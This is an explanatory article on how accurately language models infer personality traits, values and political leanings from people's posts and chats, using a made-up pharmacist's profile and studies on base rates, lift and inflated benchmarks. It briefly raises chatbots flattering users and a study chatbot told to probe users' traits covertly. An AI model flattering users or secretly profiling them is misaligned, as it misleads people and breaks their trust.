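# Flattery and the Barnum effect in personality profiles that language models write from people's posts

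## What a profile written from posts claims, and how it can be checked

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe a person from what they have written. The user pastes in a batch of social-media posts, or lets the chatbot draw on its record of their earlier conversations, and asks what sort of person they are. The model replies with a profile, which describes the user's traits, values or beliefs. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active assessment, in which the model interviews the person, from passive assessment, in which it works from text the person wrote for other reasons, such as diaries or posts. A profile written from posts is a passive assessment, so the user has not been asked about the traits, values or beliefs it describes.

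In February 2026, a trend had users ask ChatGPT to draw caricatures of them and their jobs "based on everything you know about me". Mukesh (2026), in *5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong*, writes that the prompt's simplicity helped the trend spread. In June, and again in early December, users asked ChatGPT to "roast" them. *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) describes screenshots in which ChatGPT mocks its users' careers, habits and relationships with details from past chats, some so specific that users find it hard to believe an AI wrote them. Other tools need no chat history. *X-POSE* (gokuscraper) presents a web app that collects the posts of any public account on X and has the model DeepSeek V4 Pro turn them into fifteen cards on topics such as the owner's strengths, weaknesses, love life and money.

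Many users are impressed. In *I tried asking ChatGPT to roast me*, Schwartz (2026) wrote that ChatGPT "immediately found my weak spots". *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt* (Caswell, 2026) credits a roast with revealing the thought patterns behind the writer's self-doubt. But Mukesh reports caricatures that left people confused or offended. These reactions all concern perceived accuracy, which is how accurate a person rates a profile of themselves. They are also a skewed sample, because people have little reason to post a dull or middling result.

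### Ruth's posts and Ruth's profile

A made-up case makes it easier to see what such a profile asserts. Ruth is a hospital pharmacist who has posted twenty times in three months: seven posts about repairing old bicycles, five about the local buses, four about work, and four about her cat and the weather. Among them are these:

- "Left the party at nine, was truing a wheel by ten. No regrets."
- "Two frames still in pieces since spring. I'll get to them."
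- "Filled in the council's bus survey. Nobody else at the stop had heard of it."
- "Checked every label twice tonight. Then once more on the way out."
- "The cat has learned to open the parts drawer."

She pastes all twenty into a chatbot and asks what kind of person she is. It answers in five sentences:

1. You are a thoughtful person who notices more than you let on.
2. You are conscientious: you plan carefully and finish what you start.
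3. You would rather spend an evening alone in the workshop than at a party.
4. You want your town to put buses before private cars, because fairness matters more to you than convenience.
5. Behind the dry humour, you sometimes doubt whether you have made the right choices.

Ruth wrote about the party and the buses herself, so the parts of the profile that repeat these details are summary. Similarly, a roast full of details from old chats mainly shows that ChatGPT kept those details. A claim is an inference when it goes beyond what she wrote, such as the claim that she generally prefers solitude, based on her leaving one party early, or that she ranks fairness above convenience, based on five posts about buses.

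### Kinds of claim, and what could count against them

The sentences about finishing what she starts and about evenings alone are claims about traits, which are lasting patterns in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Most research on traits uses the Big Five, which *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) calls one of the most widely accepted frameworks. Its five traits are openness (appetite for new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Each trait is a scale on which everyone has a position, so "you are conscientious" means "you are more conscientious than most people".

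The sentence about buses makes two more kinds of claim about Ruth. One is about a policy belief, that buses should come first, and the other is about a value, that fairness matters more than convenience. A value is a standard she would also use to choose in many situations unrelated to buses. The word "because" adds a third claim, about her motive, which could be false even if the other two are true. For example, she might want buses put first because she cannot drive. The profile's last sentence, about her doubts, is a claim about an inner state.

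Checking any of these claims requires evidence from outside the profile. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, list the usual measures in research on first impressions: the person's self-report (their own answers to a questionnaire), ratings by people close to them, and direct coding of their behaviour. Psychologists regard a combination as best. To check the sentence about finishing what she starts, Ruth could fill in a conscientiousness questionnaire, her colleagues could rate her, and somebody could count the bicycles she finishes. The two frames in pieces since spring are already slight evidence against it. A belief is easier to check because Ruth can say what she thinks about buses, although a vote or a signature on a petition is stronger evidence. Checking a value requires cases where acting on it would leave her worse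 off, such as whether she backs a fairer bus timetable that makes her own journey longer. There is little evidence of her private doubts beyond what she says about them.

Any measure used to check a profile can itself be wrong. Ruth may not know that she leaves things unfinished, even though her colleagues do. The psychologist Simine Vazire built a model around this gap. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* traces the model to an older four-part scheme, whose parts include what both a person and others know, what only others know, and what only the person knows. Acquaintances are best at judging traits they can see. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* (Latif, Human and colleagues, 2021), students rated "is full of energy" as highly visible and "is depressed, blue" as much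 less visible. Latif and colleagues suggest that neuroticism may be easier to detect in what people say about their thoughts and feelings, which is a modest point in favour of reading someone's posts.

The measures used to check a profile also disagree with each other, which limits how well any profile can score. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compared people's self-ratings with ratings by friends, relatives and partners who had known them for fourteen years on average, and found correlations from .28 to .47. Intellectual humility is probably harder to see than sociability, so this range should not be applied to every trait. Still, a chatbot that matched Ruth's self-report only moderately might be doing about as well as her friends.

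*Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* treats an open-ended interview answer as a chance to select and narrate some trait-relevant behaviour, and warns against treating it as a second questionnaire. The warning applies more strongly to posts, because the writer also chooses the topics. Ruth's twenty posts, for example, contain nothing about her family.

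### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Ruth can test this in a minute by submitting her posts again in a fresh conversation, but a similar profile would show only that the model is consistent when given identical text. A harder test, splitting the posts into two sets of ten and comparing the profiles, also tests whether ten posts are enough to go on.

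The other notions rest on correlation (*r*), which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other. Suppose a chatbot scores a thousand people's sociability from their posts and the same people fill in a questionnaire. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .4, the chatbot puts about 63 people in every 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 by chance.

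That calculation compares people on one trait. We can also compare traits within one person, for example by asking whether Ruth is more agreeable than extraverted. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls the comparison across people trait accuracy and the one within a person profile accuracy, and the same ratings can give different results on the two.

Convergent validity is how strongly a measure correlates with another measure of the same trait. A measure can be very reliable and still have almost no convergent validity. A model that gave everybody four out of five for conscientiousness would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would not distinguish one person from another. Zhu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they used language models to score Big Five traits from interviews with 518 American adults. They ran GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, three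 times over the same transcripts, and agreement between runs was at least .81 for every trait, where 1 is perfect. But when they compared three other models' scores with people's own questionnaire answers, no correlation exceeded .27. Those models are well behind the current ones, so the .27 is a poor guide to what chatbots can do today.

Discriminant validity is how far a measure of one trait stays distinct from measures of other traits. A profiler would lack it if a good overall impression of Ruth's posts raised her scores on every pleasant trait. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 participants hold twenty short guided conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then fill in a fifty-item questionnaire. Correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaire's ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. But the model's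 conscientiousness scores grouped more closely with its own extraversion scores than with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores, which suggests that it partly scored liveliness as diligence. With so few participants, all these results are imprecise. The measured correlation for conscientiousness, .42, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to about .7.

Matšenas and colleagues also asked participants how accurate each trait score felt. The average was about 4 out of 5 for both the questionnaire and the chatbot, although the two often disagreed about the same person. People who found one accurate also tended to find the other accurate, so part of the rating may reflect how generous the rater is. Prose like Ruth's profile gives a reader far more room to agree than the individual trait scores these participants judged.

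### Base rates, lift and ten statements

None of the measures so far deals with a sentence such as "you notice more than you let on", which Ruth would accept about herself and her colleagues would accept about themselves. The base rate of a statement is the share of people in general of whom it is true. A Barnum statement is one that nearly everyone would accept as true of themselves. The definitions differ slightly, because people can accept a statement that is false, or too vague to be true or false. But self-report alone can't distinguish a Barnum statement from one that is true of nearly everyone.

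Lift corrects for the base rate. It is how often a statement is true of the people a profiler applies it to, divided by how often it is true of people in general. A lift of 1 means the profiler did no better than picking those people at random. Suppose Ruth gets two profiles of ten statements each. Every statement in the general profile is true of 90% of people. Every statement in the specific profile is true of 20% of people, and five of the ten are true of Ruth.

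| | General profile | Specific profile |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of each statement | 90% | 20% |
| Hits expected for a random person | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Hits for Ruth | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lift | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Random people who would score at least as many hits | about 74% | about 3% |

The general profile contains nothing particular to Ruth and would probably score as well for a stranger on her bus. The specific profile is wrong five times, but it would score as well for only about one stranger in thirty. (The last row assumes that the statements are independent, which real ones seldom are.) Ruth doesn't see the base rates, only that the general profile has nine hits and the specific one has five, so the less informative profile will feel more accurate to her.

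However good the profiler is, a statement's lift cannot exceed 1 divided by its base rate. The maximum is 1.11 for a statement true of 90% of people and 5 for one true of 20%. High lift alone doesn't show that a profile is good, so a reader also needs to know how often its statements are right. If a statement is true of 1% of people and right for 5% of the people whose profiles include it, its lift is 5, but it is wrong 95% of the time.

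How informative a detail is also depends on the comparison group. The Spinoff noticed that February's caricatures showed gym enthusiasts with kettlebells and protein shakes, and people in public relations with smartphones and coffee. A kettlebell is a fairly informative guess when the comparison group is the whole population, but its lift is close to 1 among people who have told ChatGPT about their gym sessions.

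OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a recap of 2025 built from the user's saved memories and chat history, sorts people into types. India Weekly reports that one type, the "Navigator", covers 22.9% of users by OpenAI's count, so a description that fitted all Navigators and nobody else would have a lift of about 4.4. The recap also includes freer descriptions. In one, a journalist at Android Authority was described as speaking with "thoughtful curiosity, mixing realism, imagination, and humor". The journalist summarized this as being a nerd and called it a correct read, but "nerd" was the journalist's own word and a more specific claim than anything in the original sentence.

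Personality researchers make much the same correction under other names. Tissera and colleagues split the accuracy of an impression into normative accuracy, or how well it captures the ways someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy, or how well it captures the ways they differ. Latif and colleagues had 94 people watch clips of students talking about their hobbies and passions, then rate the students' personalities. The clips averaged 44 seconds. The researchers focused on distinctive accuracy because an observer may do well on normative accuracy just by knowing what people are usually like. Distinctive accuracy is harder to reach by chance, and Tissera and colleagues note that people generally show less of it.

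People report more good qualities than bad ones, so the average self-description is favourable. Tissera and colleagues therefore treat normative accuracy as a sign of positivity. A profiler that had no information about Ruth and described the average person would be right much of the time, and she would take the description as a compliment.

The profile of Ruth raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether it is accurate, meaning that it matches her self-report, her acquaintances' descriptions of her and her behaviour better than a description of people in general would. The second is why it feels accurate. Its accuracy may be part of the reason, but people also readily recognise themselves in general statements, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed with a class of students in the 1940s, and the chatbot may tend to tell her what she would like to hear.

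## Accuracy of personality traits inferred from posts

Most tests of whether a language model can read personality from posts follow the same procedure. Researchers recruit people who have filled in a Big Five questionnaire and are willing to share their posts. They prompt a model to score each person on every trait from the posts, then correlate its scores with the questionnaire's. The model usually works zero-shot, meaning it hasn't been trained on posts paired with the right scores. Ruth's chatbot also works zero-shot, but it replies in sentences, which someone would have to turn into scores before testing it this way.

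### Facebook posts

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) applied this procedure to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They studied 1,000 adult Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. The updates averaged 17 words, so each person supplied about 3,400 words. Because the models could process only a limited amount of text at once, the researchers submitted 20 updates at a time and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. They did this three times and averaged each person's ratings for each trait.

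Trait scores inferred by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average correlation of .29 with self-reports. GPT-4 was most accurate on openness (.33) and least accurate on conscientiousness (.26). Its correlations were higher than GPT-3.5's on every trait, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Although these general-purpose models had no training for the task, they came fairly close to an earlier program that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts, which averaged .37.

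Correlation only measures whether a model ranks people in the right order. Both models also rated people lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and higher on neuroticism, than the people rated themselves. If a chatbot gives Ruth 3 out of 5 for conscientiousness, she can't conclude that she is average, because the model may score people too low on that trait.

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) tested whether a model gives the same person similar scores from one year's posts to the next, and whether two companies' models agree. Peters and Matz tested neither. Marengo and colleagues collected two years of posts from 1,214 Italian Facebook users, about 94 per person. Roughly three-quarters of the users were women, and a similar share were 25 or younger. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each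 scored each year's posts ten times. The study's personality questionnaire had only ten items, two for each trait.

| Trait | Correlation between years | Correlation between models | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .57 | .83 | .23 |
| Openness | .60 | .79 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .44 | .64 | .17 |
| Agreeableness | .51 | .76 | .14 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | .58 | .13 |

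(The middle column averages each model's scores over both years, and the last column averages over both models and both years.)

The two models agreed with each other far more than with the people themselves. Marengo and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that both models pick up real signals of personality. They may be right, but two models would agree just as well if they had learned the same stereotype, such as that anyone who posts about parties is an extravert. Ruth would therefore learn little if a second chatbot read her posts and gave the same answer.

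Averaging repeated runs makes the scores more consistent. When GPT-4o scored the same posts several times, agreement between runs was as low as .64 for conscientiousness, but the average of ten runs had a reliability of at least .95 on every trait. Gemini was more consistent, with a reliability of about .90 or higher from a single run.

Adding more posts helps too, up to a limit that we can calculate. Suppose that scores from one year's posts correlate *v* with self-report and *ρ* with scores from another year. The average over *k* years then correlates with self-report at

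*v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)).

For extraversion, *v* was about .20 and *ρ* was .57. Two years should therefore give about .23, which is what Marengo and colleagues found. As the number of years grows, the formula approaches *v*/√*ρ*, or about .26. Averaging cancels the effects of things that change from year to year, such as a bad winter or a new job, but not the effect of a lasting habit that misleads the model, such as posting only good news.

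### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a whole sample, and Ruth wants to know about herself. If the model's scores and the questionnaire's are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related in the simplest way), the chance that both put a person on the same side of the median is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Two such scores behave like the projections of one random point onto two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is *r*. The projections fall on opposite sides of the crossing in a share of cases equal to that angle divided by π, and on the same side in the rest.

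At *r* = .29, the model would place about 59 of 100 people correctly, compared with about 50 by coin toss. At *r* = .44, it would place about 65 correctly.

An extreme score is somewhat more informative. Suppose the model rates Ruth as more conscientious than 84% of people, one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of .29, she has a 62% chance of scoring in the upper half on the questionnaire, and the best guess for her position is the 61st percentile. A careful profile would describe her as "perhaps slightly more conscientious than average", but Ruth's profile called her conscientious without qualification.

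Part of the reason that these correlations are low is that questionnaires contain errors of their own. Psychologists often correct for this. If *R*₁ is the reliability of the model's scores and *R*₂ the reliability of the questionnaire, the corrected correlation is

*r* / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Marengo and colleagues corrected their correlations only for the unreliability of the questionnaire, which had a reliability of .70 for extraversion but only .32 for agreeableness. Dividing by the square root of .32 raises the agreeableness correlation from .14 to .24. Their abstract reports only the corrected correlations, which range from .18 to .31, and does not label them as corrected. The uncorrected correlations range from .13 to .23.

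The correction does make the two Facebook studies easier to compare. The Italian correlations average .17 before the correction and .25 after, much closer to the .29 that Peters and Matz found with a questionnaire ten times as long. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for sex and age in their correlations, which Peters and Matz did not do in their main figures.

But the correction doesn't improve a user's profile. Correcting for a poor questionnaire gives a fairer estimate of how accurate the model's scores already were. For agreeableness, it raises the estimated chance of a correct placement from 54% to 58%. Correcting for noise in the model's own scores estimates the accuracy of a noiseless model, which Ruth doesn't have. She can't learn from either correction whether her own score is too high or too low.

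### Interviews, essays and chat

Facebook updates are short and often trivial, but the evidence is mixed on whether longer, more personal text leads to more accurate inferences. The 518 interviews described earlier, in which no correlation exceeded .27, averaged 2,955 words each, close to the amount of text per person in Peters and Matz's study. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, added a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and the maximum correlation stayed at .27.

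The way the researchers prepared those transcripts may have made the models less accurate. They removed punctuation and very common words, using a standard software list that includes "not", so a speaker who said "I do not get nervous" could be rated as nervous. However, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, later gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in. The correlations ranged from −.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness, and averaged almost exactly zero.

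The short questionnaire can't account for the near-zero correlations, since correcting them for its measurement error leaves them near zero. The subject matter may partly explain them. Many of the speakers were firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis or people recruited after an injury or trauma, and the interviewers asked them about hard experiences. Their answers may reflect those experiences more than their personalities. The sample's self-reports are also unusual, with average agreeableness and conscientiousness below the midpoint of the scale.

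The transcripts did contain usable information. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues also trained a model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. In two training runs it reached .69 and .72 for conscientiousness and .63 both times for agreeableness. For extraversion it reached .39 in one run and .17 in the other, and for openness it fell below zero in both. These figures rest on about 104 test participants and a single split of the sample. The interview questions also differed between groups, so the trained model could have improved its score by identifying a participant as a firefighter and predicting the firefighters' average, which would not help it tell two firefighters apart. Still, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that zero-shot models also did worst on written answers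 to open-ended questions, and that agreement with self-report rose with customisation.

Other researchers have obtained much better zero-shot results from spoken thoughts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score either recordings of whatever was on people's minds or daily video diaries. They report that the models' scores matched self-ratings at least as well as ratings by someone who knows the person usually do, and that the average of all the models did best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental-health outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* puts the sample at more than 160 people. It claims that the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do, but also says that the researchers did not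 test the models against friends or family, so the comparison must rest on figures from other studies.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the text, because their interviewers set the topics, while Wright's participants could talk about anything. If so, traits inferred from posts should be fairly accurate, since people choose what to post. But people also choose their posts with an audience in mind, which they don't do in a private diary.

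Piastra and Catellani gave GPT-4 more than 2,400 student essays and the feeds of nearly 300 X users, according to 360info. Matšenas and colleagues summarise the resulting correlations as roughly .25 to .40. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate people from single Reddit posts averaging 90 words. Its typical error, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, was about 28 points. Guessing 50 for everyone would give an error of about 29 if people's scores were spread evenly over the scale. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage because the prompt wrongly described each post as a person's answers to five questions.

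The best zero-shot results with a reported correlation come from chatbots that ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange fifteen messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a 60-item questionnaire. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions at random:

- When they told it to find out the user's Big Five traits without letting on, its scores correlated .443 with self-report on average.
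- When they told it to get to know the user as if they had just met, the average was .218.
- When they told it only to be a helpful assistant, the average was .117.

A chatbot could ask Ruth about things her twenty posts don't show, such as how she behaves in an argument. The helpful-assistant version is the closest to a profile drawn from someone's chat history, and its scores were barely better than chance. But a real history may run to thousands of messages, so a test with fifteen messages may understate what a chatbot could infer.

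The table below converts the average correlations into the chance of placing one person on the correct side of the median for one trait.

| Text | Model | Average *r* | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 200 updates | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | .29 | 59% |
| Facebook, two years | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | .17 | 56% |
| Interviews about stressful experiences | GPT-5 mini | .01 | 50% |
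| Chat that probes personality | GPT-4 | .44 | 65% |
| Chat to get acquainted | GPT-4 | .22 | 57% |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | GPT-4 | .12 | 54% |

Newer models have superseded every model in the table. The most recent, GPT-5 mini, is a small model from August 2025. The large models that people now use for profiles may do better, especially since the interviews contained information that the trained model found and the zero-shot model missed. But accuracy at this task has not risen steadily with general ability. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than older models had. No one has yet run the Facebook or chat tests on a current model, so the table shows only what older models could do.

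### How much text, which traits and which people

In Peters and Matz's study, most of the accuracy came from the first 20 status updates, about 340 words. More updates helped a little, though the gains stopped soonest for conscientiousness. Much less text than that may be useless. When Zhu and colleagues cut their interviews to the first 100 words, most correlations fell below .06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 words, the highest correlation for any trait was .22, and the full transcripts did no better. If Ruth's other posts are as short as the ones quoted, her twenty posts total about 240 words, near the low end of what anyone has tested.

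*Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation* (V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, on 20 Facebook posts from each of 142 Americans. GPT-3 had to say whether each person was high or low on each trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, always giving the most common answer scored .38. GPT-3 scored .40 with a plain prompt and .45 when the prompt included items from the personality questionnaire. A much smaller program trained on word use scored .52. When the researchers added a "medium" category, GPT-3's score fell to .23, and always giving the most common answer scored .21. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the drop shows how much a test's difficulty depends on the number of categories.

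Both Facebook studies found openness and extraversion among the easiest traits to infer, and conscientiousness and neuroticism among the hardest. Marengo and colleagues explain this with Vazire's model, in which outsiders judge visible traits best. People post about outings and ideas more readily than about unfinished tasks. The results give little support to the earlier suggestion that neuroticism might be easier to detect in what people say about their feelings. This may be because people leave their worries out of their Facebook posts. The claim that Ruth finishes what she starts is about conscientiousness, one of the traits that models infer least accurately from posts.

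This ranking does not hold for every kind of text. In the interviews, conscientiousness was the easiest trait for GPT-5 mini to infer and extraversion the hardest. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026), a study of spoken answers to pictures, also stresses that accuracy depends on the source text and on how observable the trait is.

Accuracy also differs somewhat between men and women. Peters and Matz found that the models' scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were further from self-reports for men than for women. The models also rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the questionnaires showed no such differences. Women rated themselves higher than men on neuroticism, but the models' scores showed no difference. Peters and Matz could not tell whether the models apply stereotypes or men and women present themselves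 differently on Facebook. However, the models ranked men relative to other men about as well as they ranked women relative to other women.

The findings on age are less consistent. GPT-3.5 was less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness but more accurate on agreeableness, and GPT-4 showed no age differences. In the later chat experiment, Peters and colleagues found little variation by age, gender, race, education or income, but their groups were small.

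### Inflated benchmarks

Some published accuracy figures are far higher than anything above. The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues lists a 2023 program that classified people as high or low on the Big Five with 87.9% accuracy after its makers added Myers-Briggs data. By the median formula, if half the people were in each category, that accuracy would require a remarkably high correlation with the questionnaire, about .93. By comparison, the ten-item questionnaire used with the interviews had a reliability of only .43 to .69.

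The Myers-Briggs data help explain such figures. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into sixteen types, such as INTJ. A popular dataset consists of posts from PersonalityCafe, a forum where people discuss these types. If someone writes "typical INTJ, I had a spreadsheet for the picnic", a program can identify the type from the four letters alone. This is a form of data leakage, in which the test material contains the answers. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* reports researchers' warnings that the dataset contains too much personality jargon and that the people in it are self-selected. A program that relies on the jargon would lose most of its apparent skill on posts without it, such as Ruth's about bicycles.

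Leakage can also occur when the same person's posts appear in both the training set and the test set. Maharjan and colleagues trained a program on Reddit posts and compared it with GPT-4o working zero-shot. The program's average squared error was 527, against 766 for GPT-4o. They describe the program's error as 45% lower, but it was 31% lower; GPT-4o's error was 45% higher. Their data held 935,102 posts by at most 1,568 people, or about 600 posts each, and they treated every post as a separate case. Unless they kept each person's posts together when they divided the data, nearly everyone appeared in both sets. The program could then have linked a person's favourite subjects to that person's score in the training set. GPT-4o was not trained on these scores, so training probably helps less than the comparison suggests.

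Marengo and colleagues compared the models' openness scores with a weak baseline, numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 7, and report that the scores explained 72% of the variation in self-reports "relative to random guesses". Such guesses do poorly when most people's scores cluster together. Guessing the average for everyone does better, and compared with that baseline, a correlation of .20 can explain only about 4% of the variation.

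The interview study by Zhu and colleagues contains a similar case. They sorted people into low, moderate and high on each trait and counted how often a model came within one category of the right answer. A version of Meta's Llama did so 100% of the time on three traits. But a model that answers "moderate" for everyone will always be within one category, and this version had drifted towards "moderate". On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, all the models scored close to zero. Zhu and colleagues report both measures, but the 100% figure is misleading by itself.

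### Comparison with friends

The best-known claim that computers judge personality better than people do predates chatbots. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, trained a program to predict Big Five scores from the pages that people had liked on Facebook. They had data on more than 86,000 people, and for some of them a Facebook friend had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about their personality. The program's judgements had an average correlation of .56 with self-reports, compared with .49 for the friends' judgements. The program was as accurate as a work colleague with about ten Likes, and as accurate as a spouse with about 300.

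By the median formula, correlations of .56 and .49 mean that the program would place about 69% of people on the correct side of the median and the friends about 66%, so the program's lead was small. We can also infer little about Ruth's chatbot from this result. The program was trained on thousands of people whose scores were known, and it used Likes, which are easier to count and compare than posts. Measuring accuracy against self-reports also favours a program trained to predict them. A friend who correctly sees that someone is less reliable than that person believes gets a lower accuracy score.

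Peters and Matz made a more direct comparison, but only for the 68 users whose friends had rated them. The friends' ratings correlated .30 with self-report on average, and GPT-4's scores correlated .28 with the friends' ratings. Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers. But the friends' .30 is much lower than the .49 in the 2015 study, and 68 people are too few to establish that the models match human observers.

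The models' ratings of conscientiousness agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. The friends' and models' ratings may reflect something the users missed, or they may reflect the same wrong conclusion drawn from the same evidence. For example, a colleague who watches Ruth check every label and a chatbot that reads her post about it might both call her conscientious because of that one habit.

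## Accuracy of inferred values, beliefs and inner states

Only two of the five sentences in Ruth's profile are about Big Five traits. The other three are about her opinion on buses, her sense of fairness, her private doubts and how much she notices. Posts are much better evidence for some of these things than for others.

Facts and opinions that a writer states outright are the easiest to get right, because the model only has to read them correctly. It can still make mistakes, such as assuming it knows how Ruth answered the council's bus survey when she posted only that she had filled it in. People often don't state their age, home region or political party, but their topics and wording give hints. Values are harder to infer because they show in people's choices, which most posts don't describe. Inner states such as loneliness are the hardest, because they may leave no trace in what a person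 writes.

### Age, gender and region

In *The Neighborhood*, presented at a 2026 conference, Yu, Símon and Wilson used a simulated social network to find out what a model could infer from a few minutes of ordinary activity. The 262 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and thought they were trying out a new platform. Each made a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking posts or following accounts. All the other members were bots run by Meta's Llama 3, which wrote their profiles and posts and replied when a participant posted or commented.

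The researchers waited until this point to explain that an AI could infer things about participants from this activity, and they offered each person a report. GPT-4o wrote 218 reports, each with a guess at the person's gender, age and region of the United States, and a paragraph on other traits. Participants then rated the accuracy of each part.

Prolific had the participants' gender and age on record, so Yu and colleagues could check two of the guesses independently. GPT-4o was right about gender 78% of the time and about age 43% of the time. Guessing "male" for everyone would have been right about 52% of the time. The age result is harder to judge, because Yu and colleagues don't say how close a guess had to be. In a preliminary test on Reddit posts, they had sorted ages into five bands. If they used the same bands here, answering "27 to 45" for everyone would have been right about half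 the time, which is better than GPT-4o did.

Some of GPT-4o's correct guesses may not have been inferences, because it received each participant's username, display name, bio and location as well as their activity. Participants rated its guesses about region as more accurate than its guesses about age, but some had entered their region in the location field. A display name like "Ruth" would make gender just as easy to guess.

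Yu and colleagues conclude that participants' interactions significantly improved accuracy, but the effect was tiny. The correlation between a person's number of interactions and their accuracy ratings was .093, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. It seems to have reached statistical significance only because the researchers pooled all four ratings from every person, about 870 ratings. Participants also rated how accurate the guesses seemed to them, which doesn't show that the guesses got better. The trend did not hold above 25 interactions, where people had often liked many posts in quick bursts.

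### Political alignment

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a small Llama model could tell Republicans from Democrats. The text came from 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had declared a party, and from about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. The researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, excluding any posted in those two forums.

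The table gives GPT-4o's results as F1 scores. On this measure, random guessing scores about .5 and a perfect record scores 1.

| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | .65 | .62 |
| A user's texts on non-political topics | .69 | .80 |
| A user's texts on politics | .75 | .83 |

For the last two rows, GPT-4o judged each text separately and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among its most confident guesses about each user. Guesses with the lowest confidence rating were no better than chance, while those with the highest scored above .8. All five sentences in Ruth's profile are worded with equal confidence, so the wording doesn't help a reader judge which are more likely to be right.

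"Non-political" covers two different situations. Someone who argues against abortion in a debate filed under Health has stated a political view, and the model only has to recognise it. But when someone mentions Taylor Swift in a music forum without saying anything about politics, the model has to infer their views from the kind of person who tends to mention her. Among these Reddit users, it was mostly Democrats.

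Lee and colleagues found signs of both. GPT-4o was confident about texts containing "abortion" or "minimum wage", although both parties used these terms about equally, so it must have drawn on what people said about them. It was also confident about texts containing "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Both models still did well after the researchers used another program to remove text that might be openly political. However, the results depended heavily on topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored .74 from debates about religion, nearly as high as from debates about politics, but did much worse from debates about sports, music, fashion and films.

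The accuracy of a guess based on group membership is limited by how much the group's members have in common. Suppose that 60% of people who post about buses vote for the more left-wing of two parties, compared with 50% of people in general. A model that labels everyone who posts about buses left-wing will be right 60% of the time, a lift of 1.2, but wrong about all those who vote for the other party. Even a correct guess about someone's party would not show what they think about buses, since members of a party disagree about local transport.

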